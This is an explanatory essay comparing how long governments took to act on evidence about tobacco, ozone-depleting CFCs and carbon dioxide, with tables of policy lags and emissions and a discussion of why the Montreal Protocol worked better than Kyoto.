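The US Surgeon General's committee reported in January 1964. The foreword to the Public Health Service's *Smoking and Health* acknowledges that the agency had already assessed the evidence and published its findings in 1959. Both reports therefore summarized a conclusion that official scientists had reached years before.

| Response | Year | Years after 1954 | Years after 1957 |
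|---|---|---|---|
| UK ban on television advertising | 1965 | 11 | 8 |
| US warning labels on packets | 1966 | 12 | 9 |
| US ban on television and radio advertising | 1971 | 17 | 14 |
| UK warnings on packets | 1971 | 17 | 14 |
| World Health Organization treaty on tobacco adopted | 2003 | 49 | 46 |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gains power over tobacco | 2009 | 55 | 52 |
| UK law phasing out legal sales by year of birth | 2026 | 72 | 69 |

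In both countries, the first binding rule thus came about a decade after the decisive evidence, much sooner than tobacco's reputation suggests. But the early rules were mild, and the British packet warnings came from a voluntary agreement with the industry. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document showing that companies knew such agreements did not work. The companies supported these agreements partly to avoid compulsory rules.

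Britain went much further in April 2026, when the Tobacco and Vapes Act became law (Partridge, 2026, *Tobacco & Vapes Bill receives Royal Assent*). From 1 January 2027, shops may not sell tobacco to anyone born on or after 1 January 2009, however old they become (NHS, 2024, *What is the new law on tobacco*, updated version). This should eventually end legal sales, but only as existing smokers die or give up.

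### Smoking and deaths

Smoking began to decline before most of these rules existed. *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (Jha, 2020) shows that American cigarette sales peaked in 1963, and that the share of adults who smoke began to fall steadily at about the time of the 1962 and 1964 reports. This timing suggests, but does not prove, that clear official statements helped reduce smoking. In Britain, total sales peaked later, between 1975 and 1980. By 2017, 14 per cent of American adults and 15 per cent of British adults smoked.

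The death rate from lung cancer among American men peaked only around 1990, almost three decades after cigarette sales did. Peto (1976), in *The Biology of Cancer*, describes the standard model, in which incidence rises with the fourth or fifth power of the time since a person started smoking. Someone who has smoked for forty years would therefore have 16 to 32 times the risk of someone who has smoked for twenty.

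This latency added two periods to the history of smoking that don't belong in the response lag. The harm was hidden while cigarettes were spreading, and *This is not a pipe* estimates that the lung cancer epidemic came roughly 25 years after they became popular. Deaths also continued for decades after governments acted, as they did with asbestos.

But the effect lag was shorter for some people. Jha finds that smokers who quit before the age of 40 avoid nearly all the extra risk of death from continuing, so earlier action could have saved many people who already smoked. He also estimates that every million cigarettes smoked in the United States causes about one death. Americans were buying roughly 500 billion a year in the early 1960s. By a crude calculation from those figures, a policy that cut sales by a tenth one year sooner would have prevented something like 50,000 deaths. Jha estimates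 that smoking killed about 41 million people in the United States, Britain and Canada from 1960 to 2020.

### Was manufactured doubt the main cause?

The tobacco companies' campaign does not explain the British government's delay very well, although it is the most famous explanation and critics of AI companies sometimes cite it as a precedent. In July 1962 Lord Hailsham, the minister in charge of the response, told the tobacco industry that the government accepted the scientific case. He added that it was "not the government's purpose to induce any catastrophic change in smoking habits". Berridge found that ministers called in the industry's representatives only after making their political decisions.

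Those ministers worried more about voters and how far government should interfere. Hailsham described himself as a non-smoker in a Parliament, a cabinet and an electorate of smokers. The civil servant Enid Russell Smith warned that once the state began protecting people from their own habits, it would not stop at tobacco. The Australian government took a similar position in 1960. *Promoting smoking and fighting cancer in Australian migrant newspapers, 1930–60* recounts that its health minister released findings linking smoking to cancer and said they came from the highest medical authorities, but called the matter "one for private decision".

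Money was also a factor, because tobacco duty was an important source of revenue. The Treasury fought a proposal to tax cigarettes more heavily than pipes and cigars. Officials also argued that higher taxes would hurt the poor, raise the cost of living and damage tobacco growers in Rhodesia. But revenue alone doesn't easily explain this resistance, because raising the duty on an addictive product often brings in more money.

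Addiction helps to explain why publicity achieved so little at first. In a British government survey in 1960, all but one respondent had heard that smoking was linked to lung cancer, but far fewer thought the link was proved, and hardly anyone had given up smoking because of it. This doubt probably delayed government action, because politicians waited for public support, and people who thought the science was unsettled had less reason to give it. It is hard to say how much of the doubt came from tobacco companies and how much from smokers who did not want to believe bad news about a habit they found very hard to stop.

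Recent American cases suggest that an industry can delay rules without casting doubt on the science. A 2009 law told the FDA to require graphic warnings on cigarette packets. Seventeen years later the warnings are still not in force. In August 2026 an appeals court upheld a further delay because the agency had probably exceeded its powers, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*. In 2022 the FDA also proposed a ban on menthol cigarettes. Of the 175,000 public comments it received, 97 per cent were form letters against the ban, and nearly half of those letters used the same wording as campaigns by two tobacco companies. The Examination's *How Big Tobacco flooded the FDA with public comments* (2026) reports that the government then shelved the proposal.

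## Did the ozone treaty come before or after the proof?

Britain and the United States took about ten years to adopt their first binding rules on cigarettes after the evidence became decisive. Governments acted sooner on the ozone layer. In September 1987, about two dozen countries signed the Montreal Protocol, a treaty to cut production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), six months before an international panel of scientists confirmed that these gases were thinning the layer. In *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) told a US Senate committee that the treaty he had negotiated for the United States guarded against "speculative future dangers". But British scientists had reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica more than two years before the signing, and many people remember the treaty as a response to it.

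### How CFCs destroy ozone

Ozone is a form of oxygen with three atoms per molecule instead of the usual two. Most of it is in the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 30 kilometres up, where it absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can damage DNA and cause skin cancer.

CFCs, which chemists developed around 1930, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. Manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans, foam and the cleaning of electronics because they do not burn, corrode metal or poison people. The same stability makes them dangerous to ozone. Most gases that people release either react with something in the lower atmosphere or wash out in rain. CFCs do neither, so air currents slowly carry them up into the stratosphere, where strong ultraviolet light breaks off their chlorine atoms. A free chlorine atom (Cl) can then go through two reactions:

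Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The first reaction destroys an ozone molecule, and the second frees the chlorine atom to react with another. A single chlorine atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules before it ends up in a less reactive compound and sinks out of the stratosphere.

The effect lag is long because CFCs break down only in the stratosphere and so stay in the air for a long time. The share of a gas left *t* years after all emissions stop is about *e*^(−*t*/*τ*), where *τ* is its average lifetime. CFC-12, a common refrigerant, has a lifetime of about 100 years, so 61 per cent of it would remain after 50 years. For CFC-11, with a lifetime of about 50 years, the figure is 37 per cent.

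### The first warning and the spray-can ban

In 1973 Richard Stolarski and Ralph Cicerone of the University of Michigan, who were studying rocket exhaust, proposed that chlorine could destroy ozone in a chain reaction. They knew of no large source of chlorine in the stratosphere. In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland of the University of California, Irvine, worked out what happens to CFCs and identified them as such a source. They warned of a loss of ozone that nobody had yet observed.

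The United States acted on the prediction within four years. In March 1978 it announced a ban on CFCs in most spray cans, which had accounted for about half of American use. Spray cans were an easy place to start because manufacturers could switch to other propellants or to pumps. Congress had also set a low standard of proof in a 1977 law, which let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger health. Robert Kehoe had persuaded officials to apply nearly the opposite standard to leaded petrol. DuPont, the largest maker of CFCs, had made much the same promise as Kehoe, telling Congress in 1974 that it would stop production if credible evidence showed a threat to health.

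Then the evidence seemed to weaken. The US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that continued CFC emissions would eventually destroy about 16 per cent of the ozone layer. As chemists revised the reaction rates in their models, its estimate fell to between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. A reader of these reports could reasonably have been less worried in 1984 than in 1979. DuPont scaled back its search for substitutes, and growing demand for CFCs in refrigeration, foam and solvents made up for the sales lost in spray cans. In March 1985 governments signed the Vienna Convention, a framework treaty that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits on CFCs.

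### The hole over Antarctica

Two months later, Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published measurements from Halley Bay showing that ozone there in the southern spring had fallen about 40 per cent below its 1960s level. No model had predicted such a large drop, and by Benedick's account the group had hesitated to publish because the result looked too fantastic.

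Benedick also repeats a well-known story that satellites did not reveal the hole first because their software automatically rejected any reading far below what the models predicted. Two NASA scientists who worked on the American satellite data, Pawan Bhartia and Richard McPeters, gave a different account in 2018. Their software marked readings below 180 Dobson units as suspect but did not delete them. (A hundred Dobson units of ozone would form a layer one millimetre thick at ground level, according to the US ocean and atmosphere agency, NOAA, 2026.) In 1984 the team noticed a cluster of marked readings over Antarctica from the previous October. They suspected a fault in the satellite instrument because the ground station at the South Pole was reporting about 300 units, but the ground station was wrong. The team had already submitted a summary of the low readings to a conference when the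 British paper appeared. The software therefore did not reject the low readings, though the popular story is right that scientists' expectations slowed the discovery.

Nobody yet knew what had caused the hole. Some scientists blamed chlorine from CFCs. Others thought a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroy ozone, or that a change in the winds was lifting ozone-poor air from below. If either natural explanation was correct, a treaty on CFCs would do nothing about the hole.

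### What the negotiators knew

Benedick gives several reasons for saying that the treaty rested on unproven theory. Thirty years of measurements had shown no statistically meaningful loss of ozone over the middle latitudes, where most people in industrialised countries live. The models predicted no global loss for at least another twenty years at existing emission rates. The few measurements of ultraviolet radiation at ground level showed a decrease. Most scientists regarded the Antarctic ozone hole as an anomaly because it did not fit the theory the negotiators relied on.

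In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin agreed that negotiators formally left the ozone hole out of their discussions, but argued that it still had a large influence because it made people more receptive to precaution. The dates are consistent with this. Governments could not agree on any limits in March 1985, before the hole was publicly known, and agreed to halve CFC production thirty months later.

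These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because an event can alarm people before anyone can explain it. Benedick shows that the hole was not proof, but not that it had little effect on ministers or voters, and he calls it "alarming" himself. As the chief American negotiator, he also had some reason to stress the foresight of the people who made the treaty. But other things also changed between 1985 and 1987. About 150 scientists from various countries completed a three-volume assessment of the ozone layer, which gave governments a shared account of the risk, and American industry changed its position. The hole probably brought the treaty forward, but it is hard to say by how much.

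### Industry and the Europeans

The strongest opposition came from the European Community. Benedick says its position relied largely on data from a few companies, including ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in Germany. Company executives sat on official delegations, and the Americans once found an official Community instruction drafted on Atochem's letterhead. Benedick also says that in 1985 the British government, for political reasons, stopped funding the Antarctic research that had found the hole, and that an association of American chemical companies replaced the money. He negotiated against the Europeans, so his account of their motives needs some caution. Each side also favoured the measure that would cost it least. The Americans had already banned CFCs in spray cans and wanted others to do the same, while the Europeans proposed a cap on production capacity because their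 companies had plenty to spare.

In the spring of 1987, opponents inside the Reagan administration nearly reversed the American position. They tried to have Benedick dismissed and argued, among other things, that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. Ridicule of that argument helped the treaty's supporters, and Reagan personally confirmed the policy of strong controls.

By then American companies had mostly stopped resisting. In September 1986 the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy, a coalition of about 500 producers and users, announced that it would accept international limits. Benedick credits the growing scientific consensus, but the companies also had commercial reasons. They had already lost the spray-can market to a rule that did not bind their European competitors, and they feared another such rule, whereas a treaty would restrict those competitors too. DuPont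 said that year that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them.

In early March 1988 DuPont's chairman told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic cuts in CFC emissions. Later that month, after the Ozone Trends Panel reported, the company announced that it would stop making CFCs, keeping the promise it had made in 1974. Stopping was probably easier for DuPont than it would have been for the Ethyl Corporation, whose business was leaded petrol, because CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of DuPont's revenue and it expected to sell their replacements.

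Benedick points out that the treaty's 1987 targets were beyond the best technology of the time, though people often credit its success to the availability of substitutes. Substitutes did already exist for spray cans. The treaty gave companies a reason to look for others, since they now knew the market for CFCs would shrink. Four months after the signing, several hundred industry representatives attended a trade fair for substitutes in Washington. AT&T and a small Florida company developed a solvent from citrus fruit to replace the CFC used to clean circuit boards. Users found many alternatives sooner and more cheaply than anyone had forecast.

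### When the proof arrived

While diplomats were finishing the text in Montreal, scientists were flying a converted U-2 spy plane into the ozone hole. Its instruments measured ozone and chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone. On 16 September 1987, the day the treaty was signed, the plane entered a region where chlorine monoxide rose steeply and ozone fell almost in step with it. Neither of the natural explanations could easily account for that pattern. The researchers announced their first results about two weeks after the signing.

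The Ozone Trends Panel re-examined all the earlier measurements from the ground and the air, and reported in March 1988 that ozone over the populated middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere had declined by about 2 or 3 per cent between 1969 and 1986. It also attributed the Antarctic hole to CFCs and related gases. The models behind the treaty had predicted neither the decline nor the hole, which suggested that they were underestimating future losses.

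Governments then went much further. The 1987 treaty had covered only eight chemicals and required a 50% cut in CFCs by the end of the 1990s. In London in June 1990, the parties agreed to end production of CFCs in industrialised countries by 2000. They also set up a fund to help poorer countries switch, which answered an objection Benedick had heard from an Indian diplomat early in the talks: "Rich man's problem – rich man's solution." In Copenhagen in November 1992, the parties brought the deadline forward to 1996.

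| Response | After the 1974 theory | Relative to the report of the hole (May 1985) | Relative to the Ozone Trends Panel (March 1988) |
|---|---|---|---|
| US spray-can ban announced, March 1978 | 4 years | 7 years before | 10 years before |
| Montreal Protocol signed, September 1987 | 13 years | 2 years 4 months after | 6 months before |
| Full phase-out agreed, June 1990 | 16 years | 5 years after | 2 years 3 months after |
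| Deadline moved to 1996, November 1992 | 18 years | 7 years 6 months after | 4 years 8 months after |

March 1988 is a cautious date for decisive evidence. The aircraft results from the previous autumn were already very strong, and the basic chemistry should arguably have convinced an impartial reader in the 1970s. If we use the March 1988 date, the first binding rules came before decisive evidence, but the decision to eliminate CFCs came after it. The treaty is therefore a good example of governments taking a substantial first step on incomplete evidence, but weaker support for the idea that they will accept the full cost of a solution before they have proof.

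### A threshold nobody expected

The natural concentration of chlorine in the Antarctic stratosphere is about 0.6 parts per billion. According to Benedick, chlorine levels rose for decades with no visible effect on ozone until they passed about 2 parts per billion. The seasonal ozone collapse then developed within a few years, accelerating from 1979.

The threshold arises from unusual conditions over Antarctica. In winter a ring of strong wind, the polar vortex, traps air over the continent, and the air becomes cold enough for thin clouds to form in the stratosphere. Reactions on the cloud particles convert chlorine from inactive compounds into reactive ones. When sunlight returns in spring, the main cycle of ozone destruction starts with two molecules of chlorine monoxide joining, so its speed depends on the square of the chlorine monoxide concentration. Tripling the concentration makes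 the cycle run about nine times as fast. The threshold may also be partly a limit of measurement, because Antarctic ozone varies from year to year and small early losses could have gone unnoticed.

Because of this chemistry, freezing emissions would not have been enough. By the late 1980s chlorine had reached 3 parts per billion, and studies indicated that holding it there would make the Antarctic hole permanent. For the hole to close, chlorine would have to fall back to 2 parts per billion, roughly the level of the early 1970s. The atmosphere was already close to that threshold when Molina and Rowland published their theory, and CFCs released earlier were still rising through it. Only a drastic worldwide cut within a very few years could have prevented the hole, and even that might have failed. By the time anyone knew the hole would form, it was too late to prevent it, so the treaty came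 too late for that harm even though it was signed before the proof.

The treaty came in time to prevent a much larger loss of ozone. In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues published a simulation of a world in which production of ozone-depleting gases kept growing by 3 per cent a year. This world had lost 17 per cent of its ozone by 2020, compared with 1980, and 67 per cent by 2065. The strength of sunburning radiation in the northern summer more than doubled. In the 2050s, ozone in the lower stratosphere over the tropics collapsed, once the air there had become cold enough for the kind of chemistry that destroys ozone over the Antarctic. The scenario assumes that nobody would ever have responded, which is hard to believe. But if people had responded only when they noticed the extra sunburn, the gases already in the air would still have caused decades of damage.

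### The slow recovery

The parties have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, the UN office that serves the treaty. The atmosphere is recovering much more slowly. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025) reports that the excess of these substances in the Antarctic stratosphere has fallen by only about a third since its peak around 2000. The 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic. The executive summary of the next edition, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is already published, and the full report is due at the end of the year.

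Weather can hide this trend in any single year. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest in decades. Its ozone deficit peaked at 36.7 million tons, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990–2010 (WMO, 2026). In 2026 an unusually strong polar vortex produced the seventh-largest hole in 48 years of monitoring, averaging 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. NOAA's scientists still expect recovery later this century. They estimate that the 2026 hole would have been roughly a tenth to a fifth larger if chlorine had stayed at its 2000 level.

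A gap in the treaty could delay recovery. The parties exempted ozone-depleting chemicals used as feedstocks, the raw materials for making other chemicals, because they believed that only 0.5 per cent escaped and that production would decline. Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports that feedstock use instead grew by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. Reimann (2026) puts typical leakage at 3.6 per cent of production and estimates that, if this continues, it will delay the ozone layer's recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years (range 6 to 11). MIT's *Regulatory loophole could delay ozone recovery years* gives recovery dates of 2073 with current leakage, 2066 with 0.5 per cent leakage and 2065 with none. These dates are much later than the 2040 given in the 2022 assessment for most of the world, probably because the estimates use different definitions of recovery, so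 the seven-year difference is more informative than the dates.

The parties postponed a decision on feedstocks at their meeting in November 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin (2025). They have responded faster to other problems that atmospheric measurements revealed. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11 had been rising for several years despite the ban. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions soon fell. Large parts of the world have no such stations nearby. At their November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties discussed building more, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on how host countries would run them.

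## What happened to emissions after the 1979 Charney report?

In 1979 nine scientists led by Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, advised the White House that doubling the carbon dioxide (CO₂) in the air would probably warm the Earth by about 3°C. Governments signed a climate treaty thirteen years later, the same time they had taken to sign the Montreal Protocol after Molina and Rowland warned about CFCs, but the climate treaty set no binding limits. By then the world was emitting 15 per cent more CO₂ from fossil fuels than in 1979. By 2026 it was emitting nearly twice the 1979 amount.

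Scientists had proposed in the nineteenth century, long before Charney's group met, that CO₂ could warm the planet. Measurements that began in the late 1950s showed the gas building up. The International Geophysical Year, a research programme of 1957–58 that owed much of its funding to Cold War rivalry, paid for those measurements. AIP's *International Cooperation* (2026) suggests that without that money the warning might have come a decade or more later. By 1979 the concentration had risen from 314 to 334 parts per million (ppm), but governments still had no trusted estimate of the warming to expect.

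### How nine scientists arrived at 3°C

The Charney group met for five days at Woods Hole, Massachusetts. They tried to estimate *climate sensitivity*, the rise in average surface temperature after CO₂ doubles and the climate settles into a new balance. They set aside how much fuel people would burn.

Charney, Arakawa and colleagues, in *Carbon Dioxide and Climate*, started from simple physics. Doubling CO₂ traps about 4 extra watts of heat per square metre. The Earth then warms until it sheds that much more heat to space, so

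Δ*T* = Δ*Q* / *λ*

where Δ*Q* is the extra heat, Δ*T* is the warming, and *λ* is the additional heat the Earth loses for each degree it warms. Warm air holds more water vapour, which also traps heat, and melting snow and ice expose darker ground and water that absorb more sunlight. Both effects lower *λ* and so increase the warming.

| Effects included | *λ* (watts per square metre per degree) | Warming from doubled CO₂ |
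|---|---|---|
| Heat radiation alone | 4 | 1°C |
| Water vapour added | 2 | 2°C |
| Snow and ice added | 1.7 | 2.4°C |

The group thought the last value of *λ* could be wrong by 0.8 either way, which gave a range of 1.6 to 4.5°C. The range extends further above the central estimate than below it because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in that number.

Clouds were harder to account for, since low clouds cool the surface and high ones probably warm it, so the group turned to five runs of three-dimensional computer models. Syukuro Manabe's team at a government laboratory in Princeton had produced three, with warming of about 2 to 3°C, and James Hansen's team at NASA had produced two, with 3.5 and 3.9°C. Only one of the five had been published, and the group knew of two only through personal communication. They judged that Hansen's models overstated the effects of water vapour,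 high cloud and snow, and that Manabe's understated them. They therefore took 2°C from Manabe as a lower bound and 3.5°C from Hansen's more realistic run as an upper bound, and called these bounds "at best informed guesses". They then widened the range by 0.5°C at the bottom and 1°C at the top, where high clouds made them less certain, which gave an estimate of 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

The estimate has held up well. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, now gives the same best estimate, 3°C. *Climate Sensitivity*, by the blogger justdean, reports the IPCC's likely range as 2.5 to 4°C and its very likely range as 2 to 5°C, and notes that Hansen and colleagues argued for 4.8°C in 2023. Charney's group was perhaps lucky to get so close using two teams' models, but the simpler calculation had given a similar answer.

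The Charney group could not predict how rainfall or temperature would change in any particular region, which a farmer or a finance minister would most want to know, and did not estimate what the warming would cost. They had good evidence that the hazard was real but much less evidence of how serious it would be.

### The 1983 report and the advice to wait

In his foreword to the Charney report, the meteorologist Verner Suomi warned, "A wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late." President Carter wanted to make liquid fuel from coal and shale, which would release more CO₂ than ordinary oil, and Congress was asking about the consequences. In the spring of 1980, another National Academy of Sciences panel, a small group on the social effects led by the economist Thomas Schelling, took a more relaxed view. It wrote, "We believe we can learn faster than the problem can develop."

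In June 1980 Congress passed the fuel programme and, in the same law, ordered a full study of CO₂. The study, *Changing Climate*, appeared in October 1983. Its committee, led by the physicist William Nierenberg, considered the problem serious but recommended more research and no immediate change to energy policy.

In 2008 the historians Naomi Oreskes, Erik Conway and Matthew Shindell accused William Nierenberg of playing the problem down. They argued that scientists were already moving towards a consensus for action, and that he altered the summary to favour the committee's economists over its physical scientists. *Early Climate Change Consensus at the National Academy* (Nierenberg, Tschinkel and Tschinkel, 2010) defends the chairman, using the committee's minutes and letters. The paper is not neutral, since Nicolas Nierenberg is the chairman's son, but several of its points are easy to check.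 The Academy first asked William Nierenberg to lead the work a year before Ronald Reagan's election, so his later place on Reagan's transition team cannot explain the choice. Congress had asked for a study of economic effects, so economists had to take part. The critics said he had inserted a claim that warming in the lower half of Charney's range was more likely, but that claim came from a subcommittee that had studied past temperatures.

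The defence has a gap because Nierenberg and colleagues could not find the draft sent to outside reviewers or the committee's reply, and so could not trace how individual criticisms changed the summary. One reviewer, the nuclear physicist Alvin Weinberg, complained that the whole report gave an impression of "let's cool it". But most reviewers thought the summary well balanced, and earlier reports had been no bolder. In 1979 JASON, a group of government advisers, had predicted 2 to 3°C of warming and still thought it was too soon for far-reaching action.

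The defenders seem to be right that the chairman did not suppress a consensus for action, because there was none. The committee's economists also did well at projecting the pace of emissions. William Nordhaus expected CO₂ to reach 600 ppm around 2070, whereas a common method of extrapolation gave a doubling by 2035. The concentration in 2026 is about 428 ppm, so even his estimate may have been a little too high.

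Schelling's group was much less accurate in its prediction about learning. The IPCC still gave 1.5 to 4.5°C as the likely range for climate sensitivity in 2013 and narrowed it only in 2021, so a government that waited for a better estimate after 1979 would have waited 42 years. Researchers did learn a great deal about other things in that time, including how warming affects ice, crops and heatwaves.

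The likely harm was still very unclear in 1979, so that year is an early date for decisive evidence. A more cautious choice is 1990, when the IPCC published its first report.

### The ocean hides the warming

Suomi's warning rested on a calculation about the ocean. Most of the heat that greenhouse gases trap goes into seawater, which slows warming at the surface. Modellers had assumed that only the top 70 metres or so absorbed this heat, and that this layer would adjust in about a decade. Charney and colleagues pointed out that winds push surface water down into the layer below across more than half of the ocean's area, so over a few decades the sea could absorb nearly ten times as much heat as the top layer alone. "We may not be given a warning", they wrote, until there was enough CO₂ in the air to make an appreciable change in climate inevitable.

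Recent measurements allow a rough check. While the ocean is still absorbing heat at a rate *N*, the surface has warmed by only

Δ*T* = (*F* − *N*) / *λ*

where *F* is the total extra heating since pre-industrial times. *Key indicators of global climate change 2025* (2026) puts *F* at 3.10 watts per square metre and *N* at 1.12. Charney's central figures, 4 watts and 3°C, imply a *λ* of 1.33. The formula then gives 1.5°C of warming so far, close to the 1.38°C of human-caused warming in 2025 that Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* reports. If *F* stayed where it is until the ocean caught up, *N* would fall to zero and the warming would reach about 2.3°C.

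If emissions stopped altogether, the ocean and plants would go on removing CO₂ from the air. Most models suggest that this would roughly cancel the delayed warming, so people are not necessarily committed to 2.3°C. The temperature would level off after a short effect lag, but it would stay high for centuries.

Natural variation makes a slow trend even harder to see. The average global temperature fell from 1.5°C above pre-industrial levels in 2024 to 1.39°C in 2025, mainly because El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, had ended. That drop equals about four years of human-caused warming at the present rate of 0.27°C per decade. In 1983 the Academy's committee could not yet find the effect of CO₂ in the temperature record, and in 1990 the IPCC thought unequivocal detection might take another decade or more. The IPCC first reported "a discernible human influence" on climate in 1995. By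 then, sixteen years after the Charney report, people had emitted more than half as much fossil CO₂ since the report as in all of history up to 1979. The loss of Antarctic ozone was easier to see because ozone had already fallen by 40 per cent when the British team reported the hole.

### The treaties and the emissions

In October 1985 scientists meeting at Villach in Austria concluded that methane, CFCs and other gases were adding almost as much warming as CO₂, so the danger would come sooner. They urged governments to consider a treaty. In June 1988 Hansen told a US Senate committee that the warming had begun. The same month a conference in Toronto proposed cutting CO₂ emissions by a fifth by 2005, and later that year governments set up the IPCC. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 added binding limits to the 1992 framework convention, but only for richer countries, which were to cut emissions to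 about 5 per cent below the 1990 level by 2008–2012. The United States never ratified it. Nearly every government joined the Paris Agreement of 2015, in which each country chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it.

| Year | Event | Fossil CO₂ emissions (billion tonnes) | Change since 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | Charney report | 19.4 | – |
| 1983 | *Changing Climate* | 18.7 | −3% |
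| 1985 | Villach conference | 20.0 | +3% |
| 1988 | IPCC founded | 21.7 | +12% |
| 1990 | First IPCC report | 22.5 | +16% |
| 1992 | Climate convention | 22.3 | +15% |
| 1997 | Kyoto Protocol adopted | 24.1 | +25% |
| 2005 | Kyoto Protocol in force | 29.2 | +51% |
| 2015 | Paris Agreement | 34.7 | +79% |
| 2026 | Latest projection | 38.2 | +97% |

The figures up to 2015 come from yearly data in Open Climate Data's *Global Carbon Budget 2025* (2026), converted from carbon to CO₂, with the small amount that cement reabsorbs subtracted. The 2026 figure comes from the Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) and would be about 0.3 billion tonnes lower by the older method. On this record, more than two-thirds of all fossil CO₂ emissions have occurred since 1979.

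World emissions fell for the first three years after the Charney report because of an oil shock and a recession. Finland introduced the first national carbon tax in 1990, 11 years after the report, and the first binding international limits took effect 26 years after it. After 47 years, world emissions have still not begun a sustained decline.

Growth in total CO₂ emissions, including those from clearing forests, has slowed from 1.7 per cent a year in the previous decade to 0.3 per cent a year in the past decade. Part of the slowdown comes from lower emissions from land, and fossil emissions alone grew by about 9 per cent between 2015 and 2024. Mongabay's *Record fossil fuel emissions in 2025 despite renewables buildout, report says* (2025) reports that projected warming by 2100 has fallen from 4°C before the Paris Agreement to 2.6°C.

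The 0.4 per cent fall in fossil-fuel CO2 emissions projected for 2026 may not last. Oil emissions are down 1.9 per cent, largely because the conflict with Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, while coal emissions are up. Carbon Brief's *Fossil-fuel CO2 emissions set to dip in 2026* (2026) gives a range for total emissions from a 1.5 per cent fall to a 0.6 per cent rise.

### Where emissions fell, and why

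According to CSIRO's *Global carbon budget* (2026), 40 economies significantly reduced their fossil emissions between 2016 and 2025 while their output grew, up from 22 in the previous decade. The 40 account for about a quarter of world fossil emissions.

Some of the longest declines had little to do with climate policy. France and Sweden built nuclear plants to reduce their dependence on oil, and their emissions fell sharply from around 1980 as the plants began to replace it. Germany's emissions fell after 1990 as East German industry collapsed, and Britain's fell as power companies switched from coal to North Sea gas. In the United States, emissions began to fall around 2007, with a recession and cheap shale gas. Japan's have fallen since 2013.

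Recessions have also clearly reduced the world total, but so far only temporarily. Emissions fell by 1.5 per cent in the financial crisis and by 5.7 per cent in the first year of COVID-19, and then rose to new highs.

The effect of policy is clearer in British electricity. Coal supplied about 40 per cent of Britain's electricity in 2012. The government put a minimum price on carbon in 2013 and subsidised wind power, and the last coal-fired power station closed in 2024, although gas was also available as a substitute. In 2019 Corinne Le Quéré and colleagues studied 18 developed economies with falling emissions and found that renewables had displaced fossil fuels and energy use had declined. They attributed part of the decline in energy use to slow economic growth. They also found that emissions tended to fall faster in countries with more climate policies, which suggests but does not prove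 that the policies worked.

The effect of policy is harder to separate from the effect of cheap renewables. Solar panels became cheap largely because Germany and other countries paid high prices for solar power in the 2000s and Chinese factories expanded to supply them. The growth of solar, wind and electric vehicles now offsets about two-thirds of the emissions that rising energy demand would otherwise add. About half of the avoided emissions are in China, which also produces 32 per cent of the world's fossil emissions. The Global Carbon Project expects Chinese emissions to fall by 0.9 per cent in 2026 and Indian emissions to rise by 4.4 per cent.

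### Why ozone went faster

In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that the United States supported the Montreal Protocol and rejected the Kyoto Protocol mainly because of what it stood to gain or lose from each. He took his estimates of those gains and losses from the US Environmental Protection Agency for Montreal and from Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer for Kyoto.

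| For the United States, in billions of dollars | Montreal | Kyoto |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 12 |
| Costs | 21 | 325 |
| Net benefit | 3,554 | −313 |
| Net benefit if it acted alone | 1,342 | −325 |

By these figures, each dollar Americans spent under the Montreal Protocol would bring them about $170 in benefits, mostly by preventing deaths from skin cancer, and each dollar under Kyoto would bring them less than four cents. Cutting CFCs was worthwhile for the United States even if no other country did.

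In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003) the economist Scott Barrett explained why this last point matters. Suppose that cutting a tonne of CO₂ costs a country $30 and prevents $100 of damage worldwide, $10 of it in that country. The world gains $70, but the country that makes the cut loses $20, so each government would rather leave the work to others. The Montreal Protocol dealt with this temptation by banning trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and later by paying poorer countries' extra costs. Kyoto had no comparable penalty. A country that missed its target was supposed to make larger cuts in the next period, but it could avoid them by refusing a target for that period. A trade ban would also be much harder to design for CO₂, because making almost any product emits some.

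Both accounts have weaknesses. Sunstein's figure for Kyoto's benefits depends on how much weight the model gives to people in the distant future. The economist Nicholas Stern gave them far more weight in a 2006 review for the British government, and found that unchecked warming would cost at least 5 per cent of world output a year, against about 1 per cent for preventing most of it. That strengthens the case for cutting emissions worldwide more than the case that Kyoto was a good bargain for the United States, since most of the benefit would still go to other countries. Sunstein also values Kyoto as a finished policy, though its supporters saw it as a first step, as the Montreal Protocol turned out to be. Cost estimates made before anyone has tried to cut a pollutant can also be far too high, as they were for CFCs.

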